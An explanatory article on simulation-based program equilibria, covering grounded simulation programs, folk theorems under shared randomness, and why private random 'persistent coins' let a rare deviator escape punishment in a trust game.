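# Why private randomness weakens punishment when programs cooperate by simulating each other

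## How can programs that simulate each other sustain cooperation?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses an action in an ordinary game, and the payoffs are those of the ordinary game. Each program receives the other programs' source code, which it may read or run before it outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs from which no player gains by being the only one to switch to another program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies program games as a model of AI agents, transparent institutions and contracts that run as code, because in each case one party may be able to read how another will decide.

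The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a simple version in his podcast interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player either defects, adding 1 to their own payoff, or cooperates, adding 3 to the other player's. The cells below give player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
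|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

### Programs that compare source text

Programs can do better by cooperating if the other program's text is identical to their own and defecting otherwise. If both players submit this copy-checking program, each earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. So neither player gains by switching. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the rule to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later presented it again.

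Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, extended the trick from the prisoner's dilemma to games in general. His theorem rests on two definitions.

A payoff profile lists each player's expected payoff. It is feasible if some combination of strategies produces it, where players may choose their actions at random but must do so independently of each other. A shared lottery would make more profiles feasible. For example, two people who use the same coin toss to choose between two meeting places always go to the same place, but if each tosses their own fair coin, they go to different places half the time.

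A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players, mixing independently, can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. In symbols, for player *i* it is

min over *s*₋ᵢ of [ max over *a*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*s*₋ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) ],

where *s*₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, *a*ᵢ for player *i*'s action and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the harshest thing one player can do is defect. The best reply is to defect as well, so each player's minimax payoff is 1.

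A folk theorem is a result that every feasible payoff profile giving each player at least the minimax payoff (in some versions, strictly more) can be an equilibrium outcome. Economists had long known such theorems for repeated games, in which players can punish a deviation in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved one for program games, which have only one round. His program stores each player's strategy in the agreed profile and, for every player, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. It compares the other players' program texts with its own. If one differs, it plays its part in punishing the player who submitted that text. If all of them match, it plays its part in the agreed profile. Everyone else therefore punishes a lone deviator in the same round, and the deviator gets at most the minimax payoff.

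The theorem allows many outcomes, some of them unequal. In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of one player who cooperates 60 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. The first then earns 3.4 and the second 1.8, and since both exceed 1, the arrangement can be an equilibrium. An outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects cannot be an equilibrium, because the cooperator would earn 0 and could secure 1 by defecting.

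These equilibria are fragile because they depend on comparing the programs' texts. If one program has an extra space or a harmless rewording, such as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", the texts don't match and both programs defect. Two people who write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, would have to agree on every character in advance. They might manage that for a three-line program, but it is hard to imagine for complicated software.

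### Running the other program instead of reading it

The remedy is to let a program respond to what another program does, whatever its text looks like. One way is to prove what the other program will do. Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent cooperates with them. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs cooperate with each other. But as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible in practice to prove much about an opponent such as a large neural network.

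A program can run its opponent's program and copy the resulting action without understanding the code. If both programs do this, neither reaches a decision, because each simulation starts another and the process loops forever, as the essay *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, broke the loop with a random draw. (Later papers date the article 2019, after its journal volume.) With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

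Suppose both players submit this program. Player 1's program will probably simulate player 2's, which will probably simulate player 1's, and so on down a chain. The probability that the chain reaches *k* simulations is (1 − ε)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is (1 − ε)/ε, or nine simulations when ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate and earn 3.

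Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last move. The ε case corresponds to the first round, and the simulation's result corresponds to the opponent's last move, although the players meet only once.

Would an opponent do better by defecting some of the time? Let one player keep Oesterheld's program while the other submits a program that defects against it with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program cooperates blindly with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the deviating program, which defects in that run with probability *q*, and copies the result. It therefore defects with probability *q*(1 − ε). The deviating player gains 1 with probability *q* from their own defection, and receives 3 whenever Oesterheld's program cooperates. The expected payoff is

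*q* + 3[1 − *q*(1 − ε)] = 3 + *q* − 3*q*(1 − ε).

Mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Defecting with probability *q* adds *q* to a player's payoff and subtracts 3*q*(1 − ε), so there is no net gain if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, which means ε is at most 2/3. With ε at 0.1, a player who always defects earns 1.3 and one who defects half the time earns 2.15. With ε at 0.8, simulation happens too rarely to deter defection, and a player who always defects earns 3.4. The players can use different values of ε. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld's condition is that both values lie between 0 and 2/3 and at least one is above 0, since one player cooperating without simulating is enough to end the chain of simulations.

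This calculation depends only on how often the deviator defects and how often the other program does. Whether they defect on the same occasions doesn't matter, because each payoff in this game is the sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions.

An extra space in the opponent's code no longer matters, because it doesn't change what the code does when it runs. Oesterheld showed in the same note that his program and the proof-seeking programs, which are designed quite differently, cooperate with each other, and that these mixed pairs are also equilibria (for one variant of the proof-seeker that is more suspicious, only with suitable settings). However, Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that the literature has not turned robustness into a formal solution concept, and that a game theorist at a conference had found this strange.

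The program also earns less than it could against an opponent who cooperates unconditionally, which the equilibrium analysis does not show. It cooperates and earns 3, where defecting would have earned 4. Filan thought this rather sad. Oesterheld was less sure, because a program that looks like an unconditional cooperator may come from a player who drew it at random from a set of programs, some of which test how others treat cooperators.

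### The grounded simulation program

Oesterheld's program can respond to only one simulated action of one opponent, so it can't follow a policy such as "defect if anyone has ever defected". It is also poorly suited to games with three or more players, because a program that starts several new simulations at every level may never halt.

In a paper in the AAAI conference proceedings, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) get around both restrictions by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. They call the new program an εGroundedπBot; a plainer name is "grounded simulation program".

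The construction depends on treating a program that randomises as a deterministic program with one more input, an endless list of numbers *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, each drawn separately and uniformly between 0 and 1. Anyone who runs the program must supply such a list and can choose which one. Algorithm 2 in the paper, the version for private random numbers, works as follows.

```
Input:  the other players' programs, and a list r0, r1, r2, ...
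1.  T = index of the first number in the list that is below ε
2.  for each round t from 1 to T:
3.      for each player j:
4.          run j's program on the list with its first
            T + 1 − t numbers removed; record its action
5.  output the action that policy π prescribes
            after the recorded history
```

Line 1 sets the random time step *T*, which determines how many earlier rounds the program simulates. With probability ε, the first random number is below ε, so *T* is 0 and the program skips the loop and acts without simulating anyone. In general, *T* equals *t* with probability (1 − ε)^*t* × ε.

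Lines 2 to 4 build the history of an imaginary repeated game. In each round the program runs everybody's program, including its own. Line 4 removes numbers from the list so that the simulations eventually stop. The first number below ε stood at position *T* in the original list. After *T* + 1 − *t* numbers are removed, it stands at position *t* − 1, so a grounded simulation program that receives the shortened list computes a time step of *t* − 1. A program therefore simulates others only at lower time steps than its own. Simulation stops at time step 0, so every branch ends at the same number in the list, however many branches there are.

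In line 5, the policy π turns the history into an action. It can be any computable rule, and it may use the numbers up to *r*_*T* if it needs to randomise. For the prisoner's dilemma, a natural choice is to cooperate unless the history contains a defection.

For example, if ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.73, 0.41, 0.06, 0.88, then *T* = 2, because the third number, *r*₂, is the first below 0.1. If both players submit the program with the policy just described, the runs proceed as follows.

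| Run | List received | Time step | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, both programs | 0.06, 0.88, … | 0 | cooperate, with no history |
| Round 2, both programs | 0.41, 0.06, 0.88, … | 1 | cooperate, after round 1 |
| Actual run | 0.73, 0.41, 0.06, 0.88, … | 2 | cooperate, after rounds 1 and 2 |

The second row doesn't show every simulation. Each program in round 2 has time step 1, so it must simulate a round before it can act. It removes one number and runs both programs on the list that begins with 0.06. These are the same programs with the same input as in round 1, so they return the same actions. The simulated players in round 2 therefore respond to the same history as in the actual run.

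Suppose player 2's program is replaced with one that always defects. In round 1, player 1's simulated program cooperates because it has no history, and player 2's defects. In round 2, player 1's program, at time step 1, has that defection in its history and defects in response. In the actual run, player 1's program has both rounds in its history and defects as well. Because the program has also simulated itself, the history shows that player 2 defected first and player 1 defected in response. With three or more players, a policy can use this information to punish the right player. Over all possible lists, player 1 cooperates with the constant defector only when *T* is 0, so the defector's expected payoff is 1 + 3ε, or 1.3 when ε is 0.1. This is the same as against Oesterheld's earlier program.

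The shortened lists also look no different from full ones. A program that receives 0.41, 0.06, 0.88 and so on cannot tell from those numbers whether a 0.73 was removed from the front, so it could be in the actual run or in a simulation inside another program. A deviator therefore has no simple way to cooperate in simulations and defect only when the action counts. Cooper and colleagues compare this with a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, in which players never know whether they are in the last one.

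Grounded simulation programs halt against each other with probability 1 as long as every player's ε is positive, even if the values differ. A program with a larger ε stops at the same number or an earlier one, so no simulation goes past the first number below the smallest ε. If the programs rerun repeated simulations, the two-player example takes eight simulated runs at *T* = 2, of which only four are distinct, and 59,048 at *T* = 10, of which only 20 are distinct. For small ε, this growth makes the expected running time infinite, even though the process always finishes. Storing and reusing the result of each run makes the expected time finite, as long as the policy is quick to compute.

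Cooper and colleagues also leave payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and they look for profitable deviations only among programs that halt against the others. In their model, a player therefore cannot gain by submitting a program that runs forever.

### Shared and private random numbers

The trace above followed one player's program and one list. Cooper and colleagues consider two arrangements for the list that the other player's program receives when it acts for real.

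With shared randomness, all programs receive the same random sequence. The paper calls this the correlated setting, where each program also has a second sequence of its own. If both players use grounded simulation programs with the same ε, the programs compute the same time step and simulate the same rounds on the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this setting.

With private randomness, which the paper calls the uncorrelated setting, each program receives only its own separately drawn random sequence. Player 1's program may be at time step 2 while player 2's is at time step 5. Player 1's program can't access player 2's numbers, so it simulates player 2's program using the remaining numbers in its own sequence. The simulated action is then a sample of how player 2's program tends to behave. Player 2's program uses different numbers in the actual game, so its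 action there may be quite different from the prediction, as Oesterheld remarked to Filan. If player 2's program defects in one run out of four, it may cooperate in player 1's simulation and defect in the game, or the other way round.

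## What can simulating programs achieve when they share a source of randomness?

If all programs receive the same random sequence, grounded simulation programs can sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can, and some that his theorem does not cover. Comparing this result with what they can sustain using only private randomness shows how much is lost without the shared sequence.

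When grounded simulation programs use the same ε and the same random sequence, they all record the same history, because they run the same programs on the same numbers. With three or more players, everyone who has to punish a deviator therefore has the same evidence and can respond at the same time.

The history leaves out the action played in the actual game. In the earlier trace, the actual run starts with 0.73, which every simulation has removed, so a program could cooperate in both simulated rounds and then defect in the game. Filan raised this point with Oesterheld. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round of a repeated game either, but there the players don't know which round is last.

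### When a program uses private numbers anyway

Each program has a private list of random numbers in addition to the shared one, and a deviator could use its private list so that the other programs no longer have a common history. Suppose player 3's program defects whenever its first private number is below 0.25. The programs of players 1 and 2 don't have that list, so each would have to simulate player 3 independently. One simulation might return defection and the other cooperation.

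The shared-randomness version of the program, Algorithm 1 in the paper by Cooper and colleagues, avoids this by monitoring the simulated programs. It takes its time step from the shared list, and line 4 of the earlier algorithm becomes:

```
4.  run j's program on the shared list with its first
        T + 1 − t numbers removed, and on the private list;
    if the program reads the private list, record R_j;
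    otherwise record its action
```

The symbol R_j means that player j used private numbers. It replaces j's action in the recorded history, so the history never depends on anyone's private list and is the same for all grounded simulation programs. A policy can punish the symbol like a defection. Punishers sometimes need private numbers too, to keep their actions unpredictable, and this adds their own symbols to the history. Those symbols come after the original offence, so a policy can distinguish the punishers from the offender. Because the symbol hides only that round's action, a policy can also forgive a player and return to cooperation.

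The program checks whether private numbers are read, even though they do harm only when they affect the action. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the output depends on the private list. Whether a program reads the list during a particular run is easy to observe. The monitor reacts when the program loads a private number, compares it with something or calculates with it, but not when the program passes the list on to another simulation. This check produces some false alarms, since a program that reads a private number, multiplies it by zero and then cooperates still triggers the symbol.

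Filan thought this rule might be hard to agree on, since people may regard their private random numbers as their own business. Oesterheld accepted the point and suggested that it depends on the game. If a thief picks one of 20 targets at random, and the others can stop the theft only by guarding the right one, then randomising in private is itself suspicious. But someone who picks a password at random has a good reason for privacy. Under the strict rule, they would have to choose it from the shared list, where everyone could work it out, and only the threat of punishment would stop the others from using it.

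### A repeated game in which one round is real

The shared history makes the program game equivalent to the repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. That game lasts exactly *t* rounds with probability (1 − ε)^(*t* − 1) × ε, which is also the probability that the programs' common time step is *t* − 1. At that time step, the programs have simulated *t* − 1 rounds and play round *t* for real. Oesterheld explained to Filan that the random draw only determines which round is real.

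The payoffs differ by a constant factor. Write *u*_*t* for a player's expected payoff in round *t*, if the game gets that far. A player in the repeated game collects a payoff in every round, with an expected total of Σ (1 − ε)^(*t* − 1) *u*_*t*. In the program game only the last round pays, and its expected value is Σ ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1) *u*_*t*. So

expected payoff in the program game = ε × expected total payoff in the repeated game.

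Cooper and colleagues prove this equation for the case where all players but one submit grounded simulation programs with the same ε, and the remaining player submits any program that halts against them. The result therefore covers every deviation their model allows. Whatever the deviating program does at time step 5 after a certain history corresponds to what some strategy does in round 6 of the repeated game after that history. So if no strategy gains in the repeated game, no program gains in the program game. The match is exact only with two additions to the repeated game. All players observe a common random number in each round, and a player may hide an action, in which case the others observe only the special symbol.

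A central device can produce the same equivalence. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study a device that shows the players a simulation of their own encounter. The simulated players have such a device too, and so on, until an attempt to start a simulation fails. Each attempt has, say, a 1 per cent chance of failing. The simulations must be nested because, if the simulated players had no device, anyone shown a simulation would know that the encounter was real and could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues describe their program as, very roughly, a decentralised version of this device, because each program runs the simulations for itself.

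An earlier construction by DiGiovanni and Clifton uses a shared device to stop all simulations at the same depth. Its simulated programs return the probabilities with which they would choose each action, so one simulation is enough to detect a program that defects a quarter of the time. A grounded simulation program gets only one action from each run, so it has to collect evidence over many simulated rounds.

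### The folk theorem with shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues use the equivalence to carry a folk theorem over from repeated games. If the players could reach a payoff profile with a shared lottery, and it gives each of them strictly more than the minimax payoff, then for small enough ε there is an equilibrium of grounded simulation programs with exactly those payoffs.

The proof begins with a fixed sequence of actions, one for each player in each round, whose average payoffs over the possible real rounds are the desired ones. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1991 that such a sequence exists for small ε and can keep the average payoff from any round onwards close to the target. Without this second property, a player who faced a long run of bad rounds might prefer punishment to continuing. If someone leaves the sequence, the others hold the first deviator to the minimax payoff from the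 next round on.

Suppose that deviating brings a player at most *M* extra in the round where it happens, and that the agreed sequence is worth at least *d* more per round than punishment. After any round, the repeated game continues for (1 − ε)/ε further rounds on average. So deviating does not pay if

*M* ≤ *d* × (1 − ε)/ε.

The right-hand side grows without limit as ε shrinks, so a small enough ε always satisfies the condition.

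The fixed sequence can also serve as a shared lottery. Suppose the two people with two meeting places agree on the first place in odd time steps and the second in even ones. Their programs always compute the same time step, so they always meet. With ε at 0.1, they meet at the first place about 53 per cent of the time, and a less regular sequence can make it exactly half. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't include this outcome, because it assumes that the players randomise independently. It does include profiles in which some player gets exactly the minimax payoff, which the shared-randomness theorem leaves out.

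The shared sequence does not make punishments harsher, because the deviator receives it too. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) analyses a game in which three teammates and one opponent each call heads or tails, and the team wins if all four calls match. If the teammates randomise independently, they can guarantee at most a 1/8 chance of winning. Sharing a die that the opponent cannot see raises this to 1/2. If the opponent also sees the die, it doesn't help the team. The opponent can choose the best reply to each result, so the team does at least as well by picking its most favourable result and always playing as if the die had shown it. Similarly, punishers in the program game can't surprise a deviator with numbers from the shared sequence. If the punishment requires unpredictable actions, they have to mix independently with their private numbers, so the minimax payoff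 in the theorem is still the one for independent mixing.

Folk theorems allow bad outcomes as well as good ones. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, a threat forces one player to cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of 10. Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists often see folk theorems as positive results, but that he has very mixed feelings about them because a player can end up with almost any payoff above the worst punishment.

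### Three pirates and their lawyers

Cooper and colleagues test the theorem on a game in which punishment requires two players. Three pirates have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to take more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split.

| Choices | Gold pieces |
|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 10 each |
| One defects; at most one of the others hires a lawyer | 14 for the defector, 0 for the others |
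| Two defect | 14 for each defector, 0 for the third pirate |
| All three defect | 14 each for pirates 1 and 2, 0 for pirate 3 |
| One hires a lawyer, the others cooperate | 9 for the pirate with the lawyer, 10 for the others |
| Two or three hire lawyers | 9 each, whatever any third pirate does |

Defectors drop the rest of the gold in the sea. A lone lawyer can't stop a defector, and the pirate who hired the lawyer has no gold left to pay the fee. If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers can enforce a fair split even against a defector, though everyone ends up with one piece less than if they had all cooperated.

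In the ordinary game, cooperation by all three pirates is not an equilibrium, because each could get 14 by defecting. Pirates 1 and 2 each have a minimax payoff of 9, since either of them gets 14 from defecting unless both of the others hire lawyers. Pirate 3 has a minimax payoff of 0, because pirates 1 and 2 can both defect and leave nothing. The folk theorem applies because cooperation gives each pirate 10, which is more than their minimax payoff.

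The equilibrium policy is to cooperate if the history contains only cooperation and to hire a lawyer otherwise. The special symbol does not count as cooperation, so a history containing it also leads to hiring a lawyer.

Suppose pirate 1 switches to a program that defects with probability *q* and draws its randomness from the shared sequence. The program finds the first number below ε and defects if the next number is below *q*. Simulations remove numbers only from the front of the sequence and never reach that next number, so pirate 1 defects either in every round, simulated and actual, or in none.

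With probability 1 − *q*, pirate 1 cooperates and gets 10. With probability ε*q*, pirate 1 defects at time step 0, when the others have no history and cooperate, and gets 14. With probability (1 − ε)*q*, pirate 1 defects at a later time step. Both of the others then have the defection in their history, both hire lawyers, and pirate 1 gets 9. The expected payoff is

10(1 − *q*) + 14ε*q* + 9(1 − ε)*q* = 10 − *q* + 5ε*q*.

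A pirate who defects gets no more than 10 if ε is at most 1/5. When ε is 0.1, a pirate who always defects gets 9.5 and one who defects half the time gets 9.75. When ε is 0.3, a pirate who always defects gets 10.5, and cooperation breaks down. The calculation depends on pirates 2 and 3 hiring their lawyers on the same occasions, which shared randomness guarantees and private randomness does not.

Cooper and colleagues reach the same limit for every kind of deviation. A pirate who first deviates in the real round gains at most 4, because the others are still cooperating. If the first deviation comes in an earlier, simulated round, both of the others hire lawyers and the pirate loses at least 1. The round of a first deviation is the real one with probability ε, and the real one comes later with probability 1 − ε. Deviating therefore brings no expected gain if 4ε ≤ 1 − ε, which means that ε is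 at most 1/5. The general condition above gives the same result with *M* = 4 and *d* = 1.

Waiting to defect doesn't help either. When ε is 0.1, a pirate who first defects at time step 5 gains 4 with probability 0.059 and loses 1 with probability 0.531, for an average loss of about 0.3.

Pirate 1 has a lower expected payoff with a private coin than with the shared one. If pirate 1's program reads a private number in every run, the other programs record the special symbol in every simulated round, even when the coin lands on cooperation. The other pirates then hire lawyers at every time step above 0, and pirate 1's expected payoff is 9 + ε + 4ε*q*. If ε = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, this is 9.3, compared with 9.75 for the shared coin.

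### What the players have to agree on

All of this requires the players to use the same random sequence and the same ε. Filan found that worrying because there are many public sources of random numbers, and the players would have to choose the same one and the same way of turning it into time steps. Oesterheld agreed that this is a disadvantage compared with his original program, which needs no such coordination.

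Suppose the players share the list 0.73, 0.41, 0.06, 0.88 and so on, but one uses an ε of 0.1 and the other an ε of 0.5. The first program computes a time step of 2 and the second a time step of 1. Both programs still halt and may well cooperate, but no ordinary repeated game describes their play, so the theorem no longer applies.

If the players choose two unrelated public sequences, they lose more. Oesterheld noted in a correction to the interview transcript that this returns them to the setting with private randomness. Each program simulates a repeated game in which everyone uses the same numbers, but the two programs simulate different games, and the actions they finally play are uncorrelated.

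## How does a private coin hide a deviation?

With private randomness, a player can deviate some of the time, and a program that simulates the player will detect this no more often than the deviation happens, however many rounds it simulates. When the program does punish, it often does so on an occasion when the player did not deviate. Both effects appear with just one deviator and one punisher.

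Cooper and colleagues use a trust game in which player 1 receives $3 and can either keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be fair and return $4, or be greedy and return nothing.

| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |

Both players do better than their minimax payoffs, 3 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, if player 1 sends the money and player 2 is fair. Text-comparing programs can sustain this outcome, and so can grounded simulation programs with shared randomness. Suppose player 1 submits a grounded simulation program that sends the money unless its history contains a greedy action, and the agreed program for player 2 is always fair.

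If player 2 switches to a program that is always greedy, player 1's program sends the money only at time step 0, when it has no history. Player 2's expected payoff is then 6ε, or 0.60 when ε is 0.1, compared with 2 for being fair. Player 2 therefore needs a subtler program to gain from deviating.

### A coin that no simulation removes

The deviating program that Cooper and colleagues construct uses the same kind of coin as pirate 1 did with the shared sequence. It deviates if *r*_*T*+1, the number after the first one below ε, is below *q*, and otherwise does whatever the agreed program would have done. The program needs the value of ε, which player 2 can read in player 1's code. If several opponents use different values, the smallest one works against all of them. The number *r*_*T*+1 is independent of *T* and of everything before it, so the program deviates with probability *q* at every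 time step.

At time step *T*, player 1's program removes at most *T* numbers from the front of its list, so the coin survives in every simulation, including nested ones.

This example reuses the list 0.73, 0.41, 0.06, 0.88, with ε = 0.1 and *q* = 0.25. Player 1's program is at time step 2 and simulates player 2 twice.

| Simulated round | List that player 2's program receives | First number below 0.1 | Next number | Action |
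|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06, 0.88, … | 0.06 | 0.88 | fair |
| 2 | 0.41, 0.06, 0.88, … | 0.06 | 0.88 | fair |

Both simulations use the same 0.88, so they must give the same result. If the fourth number were 0.12 instead, player 2's program would be greedy in both rounds. A random draw like this, which keeps one value throughout a program's run, is called a persistent coin.

In the actual game, player 2's program runs on player 2's own list. Suppose that list begins 0.35, 0.02, 0.17. The program finds 0.02, reads the next number, 0.17, and plays greedily. But player 1's program has recorded two fair rounds and sends the money, so player 2 gets $6.

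Player 1's program can detect the deviation only if it simulates at least one round, which has probability 1 − ε, and if the coin in its own list falls below *q*. The detection probability is therefore at most

*q*(1 − ε).

In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that a deviator has to be fairly clever about how they deviate, because the other players simulate them many times. A program with a long history might otherwise detect even a player who defects with low probability.

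A less clever deviator tosses afresh at each time step. For example, player 2's program could use the first number of whatever list it receives, rescaled so that the chance of greed is always *q*. Each simulated round starts at a different number, so each has its own toss. The chance that *t* rounds contain no greedy action is (1 − *q*)^*t*. If player 1's policy takes the whole history into account, it catches this deviator with probability

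1 − Σ ε(1 − ε)^*t* (1 − *q*)^*t* = 1 − ε / [1 − (1 − ε)(1 − *q*)],

where the sum runs over all time steps from 0 upwards. For a player who is greedy 5 per cent of the time, the two coins compare as follows.

| ε | Average number of simulated rounds | Detection, fresh coin | Detection, persistent coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.83 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.98 | 0.050 |

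A smaller ε makes the history longer, and a longer history almost certainly shows a deviation by the player with the fresh coin. The extra rounds don't help detect a deviation by the player with the persistent coin, because all 999 repeat the result of one toss.

For a given frequency of greedy actions, no deviation is harder to detect than one that uses the persistent coin. In the last simulated round, player 1's program removes only one number from its list, and the shortened list has the same statistical properties as a full one. So if player 2 is greedy with overall probability *q*, that round alone contains a greedy action with probability *q*. A policy that reacts to any greedy action therefore detects the deviation with probability at least *q*(1 − ε), and with the persistent coin the probability is exactly *q*(1 − ε).

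Player 2's program follows the same rule in a simulation as in the actual game and is greedy equally often in both, so it doesn't hide its deviation by recognising simulations. A program that read the source text would find the coin there, but a grounded simulation program can use only the recorded actions.

### Punishment on the wrong occasions

A low detection rate isn't necessarily a problem. If a program deviates one time in twenty, penalizing it one time in twenty may be enough, depending on whether the penalties coincide with the deviations.

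Player 1's program uses a number from player 1's list to decide whether to punish, and player 2's program uses a number from player 2's list to decide whether to be greedy. The two numbers are independent, so player 1 punishes with probability *q*(1 − ε) whether player 2 is in fact greedy or fair. Oesterheld told Filan that catching the deviation is uncorrelated with the deviator "actually deviating in the actual situation".

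With *q* at 1/4 and ε close to 0, the game ends in one of four ways.

| What happens in the game | What player 1's program recorded | Player 1's action | Probability | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 is fair | only fair actions | sends | 9/16 | 2 |
| Player 2 is fair | greedy actions | keeps | 3/16 | 0 |
| Player 2 is greedy | only fair actions | sends | 3/16 | 6 |
| Player 2 is greedy | greedy actions | keeps | 1/16 | 0 |

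When player 2 is greedy, it still receives the money three times out of four. When player 1 keeps the money, player 2 would have been fair three times out of four. With a shared coin and ε close to 0, the two middle rows would have probability 0. Player 2 would be fair and receive the money with probability 3/4, and would be greedy and receive nothing with probability 1/4.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difference between predicting an action and knowing only its probability. The robot picks each move with probability 1/3. An opponent who can predict the robot's random number generator wins every game, but one who learns only the three probabilities gains no advantage. A grounded simulation program with private randomness learns even less, because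 it sees only actions, and against a persistent coin it effectively has a single observation.

Under shared randomness, too, the history leaves out the action in the actual game. The deviator can't exploit this in the trust game, because player 2 has to choose where in the shared list to put the coin. If the program uses the first number, the real toss is independent of the simulated ones, but each simulated round has its own toss, and a long history will almost certainly contain greed. If the program uses the number after position *T*, the simulated rounds all agree, but they also agree with the actual game. (A coin from player 2's separate private list would trigger the special symbol, which player 1's policy can punish.)

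Private randomness removes this dilemma. The tosses in player 1's simulations all agree with each other, while the real toss comes from a different list. For ε at 0.01 and *q* at 0.05, player 2's expected payoffs are:

| | Shared randomness | Private randomness |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh coin** | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| **Persistent coin** | 1.90 | 2.09 |

Playing fair earns 2, so deviating is worthwhile only with the persistent coin and private randomness. The fresh coin does very badly in both settings because player 1 keeps the money 83 per cent of the time.

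### Why rare greed pays

If ε is close to 0, player 1 sends the money with probability 1 − *q*. When that happens, player 2 gets 2 from being fair and 6 from being greedy, which averages 2 + 4*q*. Since the two draws are independent, the expected payoff is the product

(1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) = 2 + 2*q* − 4*q*².

This is more than 2 for every *q* between 0 and 1/2, and peaks at 2.25 when *q* is 1/4. Player 1's expected payoff there has fallen from 4 to 3, which is no more than player 1 would get by always keeping the money.

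With a shared coin, player 2 is fair with probability 1 − *q* and gets 2. With probability *q* player 2 is greedy, and this succeeds only at time step 0. The expected payoff is

2(1 − *q*) + 6ε*q* = 2 − 2*q* + 6ε*q*,

which is at most 2 as long as ε is at most 1/3. For *q* at 1/4 and ε close to 0, it is 1.50.

Player 1 can't choose a better policy. If the coin in player 1's list comes out at *q* or above, the recorded history is the same one that the agreed programs would have produced. Player 1's program has to send the money after such a history, or it would break the agreement even with a fair player 2. After any other history, its harshest response is to keep the money, which the policy already does. A smaller ε doesn't help either, because the formula already assumes that ε is close to 0. With ε at 0.1 and *q* at 1/4, player 2 gets 2.325. So no grounded simulation programs can sustain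 sending and fairness in this game, though player 1 could repair the arrangement with a different program that simulates player 2 twice on separate random numbers.

Oesterheld told Filan that game theory has no clear answer to how much to punish somebody for defecting 5 per cent more. Here the persistent coin limits how often player 1 can punish, because player 1's program can't punish in more than 5 per cent of its runs without also punishing players who are always fair.

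To see why small values of *q* are the troublesome ones, write *p* for the probability that player 1 punishes, and *c* for the probability that greed and punishment coincide. Player 2's expected payoff is then

2 + 4*q* − 2*p* − 4*c*.

If player 1 sends the money, player 2 gets 4 more by being greedy than by being fair. A fair player 2 loses money when punished. When greed and punishment happen together, player 2 gets nothing and also misses the extra 4, which is why *c* has its own term.

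With a shared coin and ε close to 0, every greedy action coincides with a punishment, so *c* equals *q* and the last term cancels the whole gain from greed. With private coins, *c* is *q* × *q*. If player 2 is greedy once in a hundred games and player 1 punishes once in a hundred, the two coincide in about one game in ten thousand. The terms in *q*, which sum to 4*q* − 2*q*, then determine whether player 2 gains by deviating.

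| *q* | Gain from greed, 4*q* | Cost of punishment, 2*q* | Cost of coincidences, 4*q*² | Payoff, private coins | Payoff, shared coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As greed becomes more common, coincidences offset more of the gain from it. At *q* = 1/2 they cancel the gain entirely, and a player who is always greedy gets nothing in either setting. Oesterheld thought that low-probability deviations are usually the bigger problem, and that they explain much of what he and his co-authors found about private randomness.

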